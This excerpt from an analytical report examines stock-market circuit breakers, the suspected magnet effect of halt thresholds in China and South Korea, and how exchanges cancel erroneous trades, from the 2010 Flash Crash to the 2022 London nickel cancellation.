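The best-measured reform is the Tenth Amendment, in force since July 2016, which changed the starting point for a stock's price bands when it opens without a trade. Exchanges now use the previous day's close instead of the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, which could be far from a realistic price. In the SEC paper *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, Hughes found that trading pauses became more than 75 percent less frequent afterward. Bad starting prices seem to have caused many of the early pauses on 24 August, so the amendment would probably have helped that morning. It prevents unnecessary pauses but does not make restarts any safer.

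Support for the Twelfth Amendment is weaker. In the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market* (2019), the exchanges reported that prices had been stable after reopenings and that the rules had worked well in the volatile markets of February 2018, but acknowledged that nothing like August 2015 had happened since. The order also ended the double-width bands at the opening, so a stock that falls within a wide band no longer has to recover within a narrow one. The exchanges' data suggested that this change might quadruple limit states at the opening, but the SEC approved it because the exchanges expected traders to adjust their quotes.

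Trading reopened in an orderly way after the market-wide halts of March 2020. Those halts stopped every stock at once, so they did not recreate the problem of August 2015, when market makers had to price funds while only some of the funds' holdings were trading.

A direct test would measure how often another pause follows in the same security within, say, ten minutes, and compare days with similar price swings before and after November 2017. The LULD Plan Operating Committee counts pauses by time of day and type of security, so its figures don't distinguish a stock's first pause of the morning from later ones.

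## Whether a known limit draws prices towards it

Traders can work out in advance the index level that will trigger a market-wide halt. If this known threshold pulls prices towards it, which is called the magnet effect, a circuit breaker causes some of the panics it is meant to interrupt. The exchanges' review of the March 2020 halts found no sign of a magnet effect, but it looked only at where prices ended up.

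The effect is hard to detect because a price that is already falling tends to reach the limit anyway. Suppose an index moves at random, with no trend and no breaker, and its daily moves have a standard deviation of 3 percent. It would then end about two days in three within 3 percent of the previous close. The table shows how likely the index is to touch a level 7 percent below the previous close in the second half of the day, for standard deviations of 3 and 4.5 percent.

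| Index at midday | Standard deviation 3% | Standard deviation 4.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Down 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Down 5% | 35% | 53% |
| Down 6% | 64% | 75% |

An index that is down 6 percent at midday will reach the 7 percent limit about two times in three even if the limit does not draw prices towards it. The magnet effect is the difference between the chance of reaching the limit with a halt rule and the chance in the same market without one, and nobody can observe the market both ways on the same day.

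### Selling early for fear of being locked in

The simplest explanation for a magnet effect is that people who have to sell don't want to be stuck with their shares when trading stops. Suppose a fund must sell 200,000 shares by the close. It would rather sell half at 2 p.m. and half at 3 p.m., because new buyers arrive in between and the price recovers a little. If the index is close to a threshold that would close the market for the day, the fund may sell everything at 2 p.m. and accept a worse price. Other sellers reason the same way, so the same total number of shares reaches the market all at once and pushes the index through the threshold.

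Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, modelled this argument formally. In his model, a breaker leads traders to bring their trades forward and can make prices more variable. He also considered a halt that covers both a main market and a smaller one. If traders move to the smaller market, prices vary less on the main market and more on the smaller one. Someone who studies only the main market could therefore conclude that the breaker had calmed trading when it had shifted trading elsewhere.

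### A model without panic

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) showed in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that a breaker can attract prices even if nobody has a deadline or panics. Their model has one stock, which pays out at the end of the day, and a safe bond. Two investors trade continuously and disagree about how fast the company will grow. One estimates this correctly, while the other becomes too optimistic after good news and too pessimistic after bad news. Both want to be as rich as possible at the end of the day, but neither will accept any risk of losing everything. The breaker closes the market for the rest of the day once the price falls by a set percentage.

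While the market is open, the more optimistic investor borrows from the pessimist to buy extra stock. The price is an average of what the two think the stock is worth, weighted by their wealth. If the optimist has 90 percent of the wealth and values the stock at $100, and the pessimist values it at $90, the price is just under $99.

Once the market closes, the optimist can no longer sell if bad news arrives. An investor who has borrowed to buy stock could then lose everything, so the optimist has to repay the loan before the closure. The pessimist then has nobody to lend to and has to hold all of their money in stock, which they will do only at a price of $90. The price at closure therefore depends entirely on the pessimist, who has only a tenth of the wealth.

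The optimist expects this and begins to repay the loan as the price approaches the threshold, so bad news moves the price further than it otherwise would. If the threshold is $90, the market closes when the pessimist's valuation falls to $90. Without the breaker, the same news would have left the price at about $99.

The effect is stronger when the pessimist holds less of the wealth. If the two investors in the example were equally wealthy, the price without a breaker would be about $94.70, so the closure would lower it by less than $5 instead of almost $9.

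The model has several other consequences:

- The pull is negligible far from the threshold and grows as the price approaches it. It disappears at the very end, when the price would almost certainly hit the threshold anyway.
- Very large daily price ranges become rarer, because the market closes, but medium-sized ones become more common.
- A regulator who sets the threshold using data from before the breaker existed will underestimate how often it will trigger.

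In the published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) added the predictions that trading activity should jump near the threshold and that sharp drops should become more likely than sharp rises. They report that market data support the model. The 2017 draft concluded that breakers make investors worse off, but the published version finds that they can make investors better or worse off, since a halt also stops people from trading on mistaken beliefs.

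The model fits a closure for the rest of the day much better than a 15-minute halt, during which few real investors would risk ruin. It also leaves out what went wrong in 2010, such as late data and market makers switching off their systems. The 2017 draft presents the model as a benchmark for the drawbacks of a breaker, to which others can add the market failures that might justify one. The model alone can't show whether a breaker does more good than harm.

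### Reasons to expect calm

Supporters of circuit breakers expect a halt to cool trading and bring in buyers. According to *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020), the case for this relies partly on work by economists Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein. In a fast-falling market, even buyers who know what a stock is worth may stay away because they can't tell at what price their orders will execute. A halt removes that uncertainty by letting everyone see how much is for sale before committing money.

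If sellers expect a halt to bring in more buyers, they have a reason to wait, and the limit may slow the fall. Buyers also have less reason to fear that prices will keep falling. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back just before the March 2020 halts, which fits this account. Whether a limit attracts or repels prices thus depends on whether sellers expect the halt to trap them or help them, and that depends mostly on how long it lasts and how likely a second, longer halt is to follow.

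The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy concluded in an overview that in most theoretical models, any halt is worse than uninterrupted trading, because prices can't reflect new information during a halt. Sifat and Mohamad found the evidence from real markets mixed.

### China's four days with a breaker

The best-known example of a possible magnet effect is China's market-wide breaker of January 2016. The securities regulator introduced it after share prices fell steeply in 2015. The breaker was based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5 percent fall in the index from the previous close halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day.

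On Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index took more than two hours of trading to fall 5 percent. After the halt, the loss reached 7 percent in only seven minutes. On Thursday 7 January, the index passed both thresholds within about half an hour of the opening, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

The gap between the two thresholds was unusually narrow:

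| Market | First halt | Closure for the day | Further fall needed after the first halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2.1% |
| United States | 7% | 20% | 14.0% |
| South Korea | 8% | 20% | 13.0% |

When trading resumed, Chinese investors knew that a further fall of 2.1 percent would lock them in until the next day. In the random index described above, with a standard deviation of 3 percent and a full day of trading ahead, a fall of that size would happen almost half the time without any magnet effect, while a further 14 percent fall would practically never happen. A narrow gap therefore makes an early closure likely even without a rush to sell, which gives investors a good reason to sell quickly.

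The speed of the second fall on 4 January is the strongest sign that traders rushed to sell before the breaker closed the market. The index lost 5 percent in two hours before the halt, then another 2 percent in seven minutes after it. But sell orders that built up during the halt would also have reached the market together when it reopened, and the first halt under a new rule may itself have alarmed people. There was also bad news, including weak factory figures and a falling currency, and Chinese shares kept falling that month after the regulator suspended the breaker.

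*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* examined both days, including the effects on B-shares, which trade in foreign currency. It found that the halts contributed to volatility and delayed price discovery, the process by which trading arrives at a price that reflects the news. This is fair criticism of this breaker, but two days in the same week are too few to show how much of the fall the rule caused. They are also weak evidence about a breaker with a 14 percent gap.

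#### Stocks that were rising

Better evidence comes from Chinese stocks that rose while the market collapsed. Chinese exchanges also set a daily price limit for each stock, normally 10 percent above and below the previous close. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) used detailed trading data to study a small group of stocks that reached their upper limit during the collapse. The upper limit's pull on prices grew stronger as a market-wide halt became more likely. By one measure, it was six times as strong when the index was 3 percent from the threshold for a halt.

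The fear of being locked out can explain why a few stocks rose faster towards their limits, because anyone who wanted to buy had to do so before the market closed. A general fall in prices can't easily explain it. The sample is small, and stocks that rise during a crash are unusual, probably because they had good news of their own. Still, the study avoids the main difficulty by looking at prices that moved against the market.

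### South Korea in 2026

South Korea's main index, the KOSPI, provided more cases in 2026 than the US has had since 1988. According to the Korea Exchange's *Circuit Breakers in stock market*, an 8 percent fall from the previous close that lasts for a minute halts trading for 20 minutes. A 15 percent fall halts it again if the index is also at least 1 percent below its level at the first halt. A 20 percent fall, with a similar condition, closes the market for the day. The first two stages can each happen only once a day, and not in the last 40 minutes.

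Traders can cancel orders during a halt but can't enter new ones, so buy orders can't build up until the 10-minute auction that follows. Trading in linked futures and options also stops during the halt.

The exchange halted the KOSPI market 11 times, on 4 and 9 March, 8, 23 and 26 June, 7, 13, 28 and 29 July, 15 October and 6 November. 陈 (2026), in *韩国股市今年第11次触发熔断*, gives the same count. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) gives ten, apparently because the newspaper had counted the 29 July halt as the year's eighth when it was the ninth. All 11 were first-stage halts. The KOSPI had set off only six halts in the previous 25 years, according to Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026).

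#### The sidecar

South Korea also has a milder brake, called the sidecar, on program trading, in which computers send orders for many stocks at once. If KOSPI 200 index futures rise or fall by 5 percent and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends program orders in that direction for five minutes. Ordinary orders and futures trading continue. The sidecar is meant to keep a sudden move in futures from spreading to shares.

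*Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reported 49 sidecars on the KOSPI by 23 September, compared with 26 in 2008, the year of the global financial crisis. At least four more followed by 23 November, when *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported one for the second session in a row. Of the first 48, 25 suspended sell orders after prices fell and 23 suspended buy orders after prices rose (Money Today, 2026).

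#### Did the thresholds cause the halts?

The exchange kept the same thresholds while the market became far more volatile. Money Today's *Sidecar (futures market circuit breaker) and circuit breaker triggered 83 times* (2026) put average daily volatility at 1 percent in 2025, 3.57 percent in June 2026 and 4.43 percent in July. If these figures are the average size of the index's daily move, an index moving at random would fall 8 percent at some point on about one day in 14 in June and one in seven in July, or between four and five times by 29 July. At the 2025 level, it would almost never fall that far. The seven halts in those two months are not clearly more than chance would produce, since real markets have extreme days more often than a random index does.

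This calculation doesn't rule out a magnet effect, because one would itself raise volatility. But the volatility has another explanation. Funds that multiply the daily returns of Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, the two chipmakers that dominate the index, began trading in late May. Such funds have to sell after a fall. A fund that promises twice a stock's daily return and has $100 million of investors' money needs $200 million of exposure to the stock. If the stock falls 10 percent, the fund has $80 million left and exposure of $180 million. To get back to twice its assets, it has to sell $20 million of that exposure, whatever the price. Lee Jae-won, an analyst at Yuanta Securities, told Financial News that these funds, along with derivatives and foreign selling, had amplified the drop in July.

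Forced selling of this kind speeds up a fall just as a magnet effect would, but it depends on the size of the loss rather than the distance to the breaker's threshold, so it would continue even if the exchange abolished the breaker.

The timing of the halts gives little support to a strong magnet effect. On 29 July the exchange suspended program selling at 10:55 a.m. and halted the market at 12:31 p.m. On 15 October the sidecar came at 9:08 a.m. (The Korea Times, *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026) and the halt at 12:38 p.m. (陈 and 孙, *韩国股市暴跌 年内第十次触发熔断机制*, 2026). On both days the market took hours to fall from one threshold to the next, whereas in China it took minutes. The sidecar also could not have attracted prices that had already passed its threshold overnight, and the KOSPI opened 5.59 percent down on 15 October and 5.26 percent down on 28 July. A magnet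 effect could still have operated in the last few minutes before each halt, which these times can't show.

Price moves after the halts are also ambiguous. On 9 March the decline eased after the halt, and by 2:30 p.m. the index was down 6.49 percent, according to Financial News' *KOSPI Falls 6% but Trims Losses After Circuit Breaker* (2026). The KOSPI rose on the next trading day after nine of its first 12 halts, including a 9.6 percent gain after 4 March, but it fell another 5.4 percent the day after the 7 July halt. Supporters can say that the halts brought in buyers, but prices would also rebound if a magnet effect had pulled them too low, so next-day gains can't show which explanation is right.

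#### Critics and defenders

In Lee's *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (2026), critics argue that investors may rush to trade before a sidecar starts, and that orders build up during the suspension and arrive in bulk afterward. They also doubt that a five-minute suspension can change anyone's view of the market. The economist Shin Se-don replied that a correction was inevitable after such a rise in prices, and that nobody had complained during the rise.

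The complaint that sidecars fail to stop falls is stronger than the complaint that they cause them. A program trader shut out for five minutes can still sell futures, so has little reason to fear being caught by a sidecar. By 19 August there had been 25 sell-side sidecars but only nine market-wide halts, so at least 16 sidecars did not end in a halt. That doesn't mean the sidecars prevented halts, since most 5 percent falls never reach 8 percent.

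The experts in 박's *올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산* (2026) wanted the exchange to overhaul or abolish the sidecar. The exchange answered that the sidecar was meant to block shocks between futures and shares, and said it would improve the system if necessary. The 5 percent trigger was still in force in late November. The US introduced sidecars in 1988 and dropped them in 1999, after the SEC found that such halts could interfere with price discovery. Hong Kong lets a stock keep trading within a price band for five minutes after a sharp move.

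### Separating a pull from an ordinary fall

Many studies start from the moment a limit was hit and work backward. In *The magnet effect of price limits*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to trading activity before nine market-wide halts in six countries in March 2020. If activity speeds up as the halt approaches, the curve bends upward, as a magnet effect would predict. But this method includes only days on which prices reached the limit. Falls that sped up are more likely to be in the sample than falls that stopped just above the threshold for lack of sellers, so some acceleration would appear even without a breaker.

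Including near misses can reduce this bias, but the US has had too few of them. Halts in single stocks are far more common. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examines 3,271 short interruptions on two European venues to check whether trading became faster, more aggressive or more volatile near the trigger. But a halt in a single stock is a milder threat than the closure of a whole market.

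The rules allow a better comparison, because thresholds don't apply at certain times. In South Korea an 8 percent fall halts the market only once a day and never in the last 40 minutes. In the US a 7 percent fall doesn't trigger a halt after 3:25 p.m. or if one has already happened that day. A researcher could look at every time the index came within one percentage point of a threshold, and compare the times when a halt was still possible with those when it wasn't. A magnet effect should make the index fall faster over the last point, and with more selling, only when a halt is possible. Forced selling by leveraged funds and reactions to bad news should look much the same in both cases.

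The comparison is imperfect because the end of the day is busier than the middle, and people may be calmer or more frightened after a first halt than before it. Data from the same hour on other days, when prices fell by a similar amount but stayed far from any threshold, could help correct for the time of day. South Korea's 11 halts in 2026 are probably the best material so far, since at least eight of them came more than an hour after the opening, leaving plenty of earlier trading to study. Sifat and Mohamad warn that daily prices are unsuitable for this work. The theory concerns people who sell earlier than they had planned, so testing it requires records of individual orders, preferably showing who sent them.

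If such a test did find a strong pull, regulators could change what triggers the halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* modelled a halt triggered when volatility, rather than the price, reaches a preset level, and found that this weakened the magnet effect. Traders then have no fixed price to sell ahead of, but they also can no longer work out the evening before what price would stop trading.

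## Cancelling erroneous trades

Halts and price bands can't undo trades that have already happened, but an exchange can cancel a trade made at an absurd price. Under the exchanges' rules, a trade is clearly erroneous when one of its terms, such as the price, number of shares or security, contains an obvious error. In practice the price matters most, because an exchange can cancel only trades priced at least a set percentage away from a reference price, usually the last sale.

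Futures exchanges can adjust the price of an erroneous trade instead of cancelling it, and the CME often prefers to do so. Suppose the E-mini is trading at 1,100 points and a careless order sells one contract at 1,080. Under the 2010 no-bust range of six points, the exchange could move the sale price to 1,094. The buyer would keep the contract but pay 14 points more, or $700 at $50 a point. A buyer who had sold shares to hedge the contract would still be hedged, whereas cancelling the trade would leave that buyer with only the share sale.

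### Who decides, and how fast

Before October 2009 each US stock exchange had its own rules for cancelling erroneous trades. According to Hedgeweek's *SEC approves new exchange rules breaking erroneous trades*, some exchanges used a numerical threshold and others relied more on their officials' judgement. Erroneous trades increased in the volatile autumn of 2008, and how they were handled depended on the exchange where they had taken place. The exchanges then agreed on common rules.

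The broker that handled the order, not the investor, asks the exchange for a review, normally within 30 minutes of the trade. The TRADE reported that the exchange then had 30 minutes to decide. An officer or senior employee of the exchange decides, and the losing side can usually appeal to a panel. An exchange can also start a review itself. FINRA decides on trades made off the exchanges.

The 2009 thresholds of 10, 5 and 3 percent were minimums, and officials could choose to cancel only trades much further from the reference price. If an event involved five or more securities, the minimum was 10 percent for all of them.

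### The line drawn on 6 May 2010

As the markets closed on the day of the Flash Crash, officials from all the stock exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices 60 percent or more away from the stock's last price at or before 2:40. Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chairman at the time, described the agreement to a House subcommittee five days later in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (Schapiro, 2010).

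The CFTC and SEC staffs counted 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities, compared with an average of 118 cancelled trades a day in the preceding weeks. The trades covered 5.6 million shares, worth $212 million at their 2:40 prices. More than 7,400 of the trades were at five cents a share or less. Nasdaq cancelled 12,306 and NYSE Arca 4,903. The NYSE cancelled none, probably because its slow mode had kept automatic orders from running through its order book.

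None of these trades had settled, but the number of cancellations forced the stock market's clearing house to delay its end-of-day processing.

The exchanges had never published a 60 percent threshold. For an ordinary error in one or a few stocks, they typically used 10 to 20 percent. BATS later explained that the delay that day came from agreeing on the percentage, not from choosing 2:40 as the reference time. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010) criticised the process as unclear and said it had added to investors' confusion.

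A high threshold cancelled fewer trades that both sides had intended at those prices, but it let many sales at very low prices stand. The staffs counted about 11,000 ETF trades at least 60 percent below the 2:40 price, and another 8,000 between 20 and 60 percent below it. A 20 percent threshold would have cancelled those 8,000 as well.

The exchanges also did not follow their announced standard exactly. About 2,500 of the cancelled trades were timestamped before 2:40 or after 3:00, and nearly 1,200 were priced less than 60 percent away from the 2:40 price. Late trade reports may explain some of the times outside that window, but not the prices.

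#### One dollar on either side of the line

Suppose a stock traded at $50 at 2:40 and was back at $48 by the close. The 60 percent line was at $20. Two buyers each bought 1,000 shares during the crash:

| Purchase price | Distance from $50 | Exchange's decision | Buyer's gain at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20.50 | 59% | trade stands | $27,500 |
| $19.50 | 61% | trade cancelled | $0 |

The sellers' results are the reverse. The seller at $20.50 missed out on $27,500, while the seller at the worse price of $19.50 got the shares back.

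A trader who had already resold the shares could end up much worse off than either buyer. Suppose the trader bought 1,000 shares at $19.50 and sold them at $30 three minutes later, for an apparent profit of $10,500. That evening the exchange cancels the purchase. The sale at $30 is only 40 percent below the 2:40 price, so it stands. The trader owes 1,000 shares and owns none. Buying them at $48 results in a loss of $18,000, or $22,000 if the stock opens at $52 the next morning and the trader buys then.

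A price adjustment would not have left the trader short of shares. If the exchange had moved the purchase price to the $20 line, the trader would have kept a profit of $10,000. An adjustment to $45, which is 10 percent below the reference price, would have produced a loss of $15,000. Even then, the trader would have known the full loss at once and had nothing left to buy. Four of the commenters who wrote to the SEC about the exchanges' rules that summer wanted adjustment instead of cancellation, largely because a cancellation can leave a trader with half of a hedged position.

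### How the doubt kept buyers away

Market makers said they stayed out of the market during the crash partly because they risked being left with half of a hedged position.

The fear was reasonable even if such an outcome was unlikely. Suppose a market maker could buy 1,000 shares of the same stock at $22 and sell them moments later at $24, for a profit of $2,000. If the exchanges later set the cutoff between those two prices, they would cancel the purchase but let the sale stand. The market maker would then have to replace the shares at $48, losing $24,000. A one in 13 chance of this is enough to reduce the expected profit to zero. At 2:47 p.m. nobody could calculate that chance, because the officials had not yet met to choose a percentage.

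The firms most exposed to cancellations were those that helped the market by buying when almost nobody else would. *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain*, a trade-press article in WatersTechnology, complained that exchanges or regulators are likely to later cancel the purchases of firms that buy bargains in a falling market. One of the letters to the SEC added that firms unsure of their positions may trade less, or make speculative trades to protect themselves, which can make prices swing even more.

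How much of the withdrawal came from this fear is unknown, because the same firms had other reasons to stop trading.

### Fixed thresholds from September 2010

On 10 September 2010 the SEC approved new rules, on a trial basis, that set the thresholds before an event instead of after it:

| Situation | Distance at which exchanges cancel | Reference price |
|---|---|---|
| A trading pause has been triggered in the stock | 10, 5 or 3 percent, depending on the share price | the price that triggered the pause |
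| No pause, 20 or more stocks affected within five minutes | 30 percent | prices at a time the exchanges agree on |
| No pause, 5 to 19 stocks affected | 10 percent | usually the last sale |
| No pause, fewer than five stocks affected | 10, 5 or 3 percent | usually the last sale |

Officials could still weigh other factors, such as news about the company, only in the last situation. In the others, the exchanges had to review the trades without waiting for a request and cancel all those beyond the threshold. The SEC also approved removing a clause that had let exchanges depart from the percentages in "extraordinary market conditions".

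In the example of the $50 stock, the line would now be at $35. The exchanges would cancel both purchases and the trader's sale at $30, leaving the trader with no profit and no debt. They could still cancel a purchase at $34 while letting a sale at $36 stand. But a market maker now has a fairly good idea of where the line will be and can avoid trading across it.

Commenters pointed out several weaknesses in their letters to the SEC. The exchanges could still choose the reference time when 20 or more stocks were involved, so traders could not be certain at what price trades would be cancelled. Someone might deliberately cause an error in one more stock to move an event from the 10 percent threshold to the 30 percent one. Measuring from the price that triggered a pause also widened the range of prices at which trades stood. A $40 stock that fell to $36 would pause, and the exchange would then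 cancel only trades at $34.20 or less, 14.5 percent below the starting price.

BATS conceded that the rules did not give complete certainty but argued that officials needed some freedom, because the last sale is sometimes itself a mistake. The SEC accepted the rules as a first step. The trial was due to end that December, but extensions kept the rules in force for 12 years.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

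In the summer of 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest market makers in US stocks, updated its trading software but left old code on one of its eight order-routing servers. On the morning of 1 August that server began sending orders without keeping track of which ones had already been filled. According to the SEC's enforcement order, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It was left holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

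Knight's error affected far more than 20 stocks, and much of it happened in the first 15 minutes of trading, when the single-stock pauses did not yet apply. The exchanges used the 30 percent threshold. The NYSE reviewed nearly 150 stocks, cancelled trades in six of them at prices at least 30 percent away from the day's opening price, and let all the other trades stand.

Most of Knight's trades were well below the threshold. The SEC found that 37 of the 154 stocks moved more than 10 percent in price while Knight accounted for over half of their trading volume. Knight lost more than $460 million, about 7 percent of the value of the unwanted positions. The loss was so large because Knight traded so many shares, and a rule based on price can't catch that kind of error.

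According to press reports, Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, appealed to Schapiro to have more trades cancelled, and she refused. Cancelling them would have moved Knight's loss to the firms and investors who had traded with it. Many of them had probably traded again within seconds, so they would have been in the same position as the trader whose purchase was cancelled after the sale. Knight survived the week only because a group of investors put in $400 million in exchange for most of the company. A rival, Getco, merged with it the following year.

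The case is good evidence that the 2010 reform restrained officials. In May 2010 they chose a threshold when they could already see who would gain and lose from it, but in August 2012 they kept to a published one even though a major firm's survival was at stake.

### Price bands in place of review

Price bands, introduced in 2013, blocked most of the trades that exchanges would otherwise have cancelled. But exchanges could still cancel some trades within the bands. If a large company's stock was trading steadily at $100, its lower band was $95, but the cancellation threshold for a stock above $50 was 3 percent, or $97. An exchange could therefore cancel a sale at $96.

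In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC recommended that trades inside the bands should stand. The exchanges adopted this principle in 2022, after the SEC had made the bands permanent and ended the double-width bands at the opening. Cboe BZX (formerly BATS) proposed the rule first. The SEC approved it in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022), and the other exchanges copied it. The rule took effect on 1 October 2022.

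NYSE Arca explained the reasoning in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (SEC, 2022). A band arguably protects investors better than a review because it prevents the bad trade. Traders also gain certainty, because a trade that the bands allow is normally final.

Between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m. exchanges can now review a trade only in these cases:

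- The price bands do not cover the trade, either because of the type of security (such as rights and warrants) or because the trade was part of an exempt auction.
- The bands were unavailable when the trade took place.
- A fault in an exchange's systems let the trade through outside the bands.
- The trade took place after the listing exchange had declared a halt.
- The bands rested on a plainly wrong reference price, after a corporate action such as a stock split, after a new listing, or when a stock reopened from a pause without an auction.
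- Several trades, possibly over more than one day, rested on the same seriously wrong information about the security.

The older review still applies in the early morning and evening sessions, which have no price bands, with thresholds twice as wide as the old daytime ones.

The exception for wrong reference prices covers cases in which the bands are calculated correctly but from the wrong price, so they fail to block erroneous trades. NYSE Arca's filing gives the example of a company that replaces every ten shares with one. Its stock closed at $5, so the new shares should be worth $50. If someone forgets the change and the stock opens at $5, the bands permit trades between $4.50 and $5.50. An exchange officer can then substitute $50 as the reference price and cancel the trades.

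In another example, a stock pauses at its upper band of $22. The buyer who pushed it there cancels the order, so there is nothing to auction when the pause ends. The only quotes left are a bid of $10 and an offer of $90, so their midpoint of $50 becomes the reference price, and the new bands run from $45 to $55. When judging which trades to cancel, the officer can use $22 as the reference price instead.

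Both examples require a person to decide that a number is wrong. The 2022 rule therefore still relies on human judgement, but only in cases where the automatic protection was missing or started from a bad price.

### The missed opening auctions of 24 January 2023

Less than four months later, the NYSE made a mistake setting up its backup system before trading began. Its computers behaved as if the market had already opened and skipped the opening auctions in many stocks, including large companies such as McDonald's, Walmart and Wells Fargo. Some prices jumped or fell by more than 10 percent within minutes, and the bands triggered pauses in more than 80 stocks.

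By the end of the day, the NYSE had cancelled more than 4,000 trades in about 250 stocks. A stock's opening price normally provides the reference price for its first price bands, so the missed auctions removed the basis on which the 2022 rule lets trades stand. The people who traded had not been careless. A small investor's market order to buy at the opening is ordinarily quite safe, because the auction fills it at the same price as everyone else's.

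Cancellation did not help investors whose bad trades stood, or who had already acted on a trade that the NYSE later cancelled. They had to seek compensation instead. The exchange told brokers that they could submit claims under a separate rule that covers losses from its system failures and limits how much it has to pay.

### The wrong price bands of 3 June 2024

On 3 June 2024 the operator of the consolidated data feed for NYSE-listed stocks sent out faulty price bands after a software update, although the exchanges were working. Trading paused in about 40 stocks. Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares, which had closed at about $627,000 the previous Friday, showed a price of $185.10, a fall of 99.97 percent. The operator switched to a backup site that was still running the old software.

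The NYSE cancelled all trades in the shares between 9:50 and 9:51 a.m. at or below $603,718.30 and allowed no appeals. That figure is exactly 3 percent below $622,390, so the exchange probably used $622,390 as the true price. The decision was easy because it was implausible that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars had lost nearly all its value in a minute without any news.

The NYSE refused a request from Interactive Brokers, an online broker, to cancel another group of trades that were less obviously erroneous. While the shares were paused, the broker's customers had sent in market orders to buy, apparently hoping to pay about $185. Trading resumed at 11:35 at $648,000, and the price reached almost $742,000 in less than two minutes, with customers' orders filled on the way up. After the refusal, Interactive Brokers took over many of the trades from its customers, at a cost of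 about $48 million.

### Does cancellation reward carelessness?

The case against cancelling is that it rescues people who took no care over price. Limit orders would have prevented every sale at a penny on 6 May. If exchanges reverse such sales, traders have less reason to set limits, and brokers have less reason to build good controls. Buyers also have less reason to bid during a panic, because the exchange may cancel their best purchases. One 2010 letter to the SEC argued that exchanges should cancel trades only in extraordinary circumstances and focus on preventing erroneous ones.

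The case for cancelling is that ordinary investors won't use a market where $40,000 of shares can sell for $10 without any bad news. Many sellers on 6 May had placed stop orders to protect themselves, and could not have understood the danger without knowing that market makers were meeting their quoting obligations with one-cent bids. Those market makers had never meant to trade at a penny, so cancellation didn't deprive them of any gain they had expected.

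That argument is much weaker for a real bid. Someone who offers $34 for a $50 stock during a crash is taking a risk that others refuse, and cancelling the purchase penalises the person who helped. A threshold far from the market price therefore does less harm than one close to it, as long as traders know it in advance. The 60 percent threshold used in 2010 spared more real buyers than the 30 percent that followed, but its main fault was that traders learned of it only after the trades were done.

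Who caused the error matters as well. Knight controlled its customers' orders and could have tested its servers, whereas no investor could have checked the NYSE's backup system in January 2023 or the data feed in June 2024. The outcomes depended fairly closely on whether those affected could have prevented the error, although the rules cover only prices and technical faults, not carelessness. The customers of Interactive Brokers are an exception, because their broker paid for orders that they should never have sent.

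The CME's rules require whoever entered an erroneous order to compensate other traders for losses they actually suffered because the exchange cancelled or adjusted their trades. Under that rule, the trader in the earlier example who had to buy back 1,000 shares at $48 could claim the $18,000 from the careless seller. The stock exchanges' rules on erroneous trades impose no such duty, so a seller whose mistaken trade the exchange cancels normally pays nothing to the people who relied on it.

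## Undoing a whole morning of trades: nickel in London, March 2022

On 8 March 2022 the London Metal Exchange (LME), the world's main market for industrial metals, cancelled all of that morning's nickel trades, worth about $12 billion. US exchanges cancel trades whose prices are plainly wrong, but these buyers and sellers had meant to trade at those prices. The LME feared that letting the trades stand would push several of its member firms into default.

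### How a rising price forced companies to buy

The LME's main nickel contract is a future for delivery in three months. The exchange's clearing house, LME Clear, guarantees the trades. Outside traders deal through member firms, which have to deposit money, called margin, with LME Clear and add more when prices move against them. A member usually has an hour to meet a margin call made during the day.

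Suppose a nickel producer has sold contracts for 1,000 tonnes at $29,000 a tonne. This is a short position, which loses money when the price rises. At $48,000 the producer has to find $19 million, and at $80,000 a total of $51 million. The nickel in its warehouse has gained value too, but it can't pay a margin call in metal. It can instead buy contracts to close the position, but this pushes the price up for everyone else with a short position, in a spiral called a short squeeze.

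By early March several companies, most famously the Chinese metals group Tsingshan, had very large short positions. *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange* (Swift and Bright, 2023), the High Court judgment on the affair, cites a review by the consultancy Oliver Wyman. The review found that three of the ten largest short positions were made up entirely of private contracts outside the exchange, and another five partly so. The LME couldn't see these contracts.

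After Russia, a major nickel producer, invaded Ukraine, metal prices rose and the squeeze began. On Monday 7 March nickel rose from just under $30,000 a tonne to close at $48,078. Aluminium, which Russia also produces in large quantities, fell 3 percent that day. In an email to colleagues that evening, one LME manager attributed the first 10 to 15 percent of nickel's rise to the threat of sanctions and the rest to forced buying. The email appears in the *Final Notice* (2025), in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explained why it was fining the exchange.

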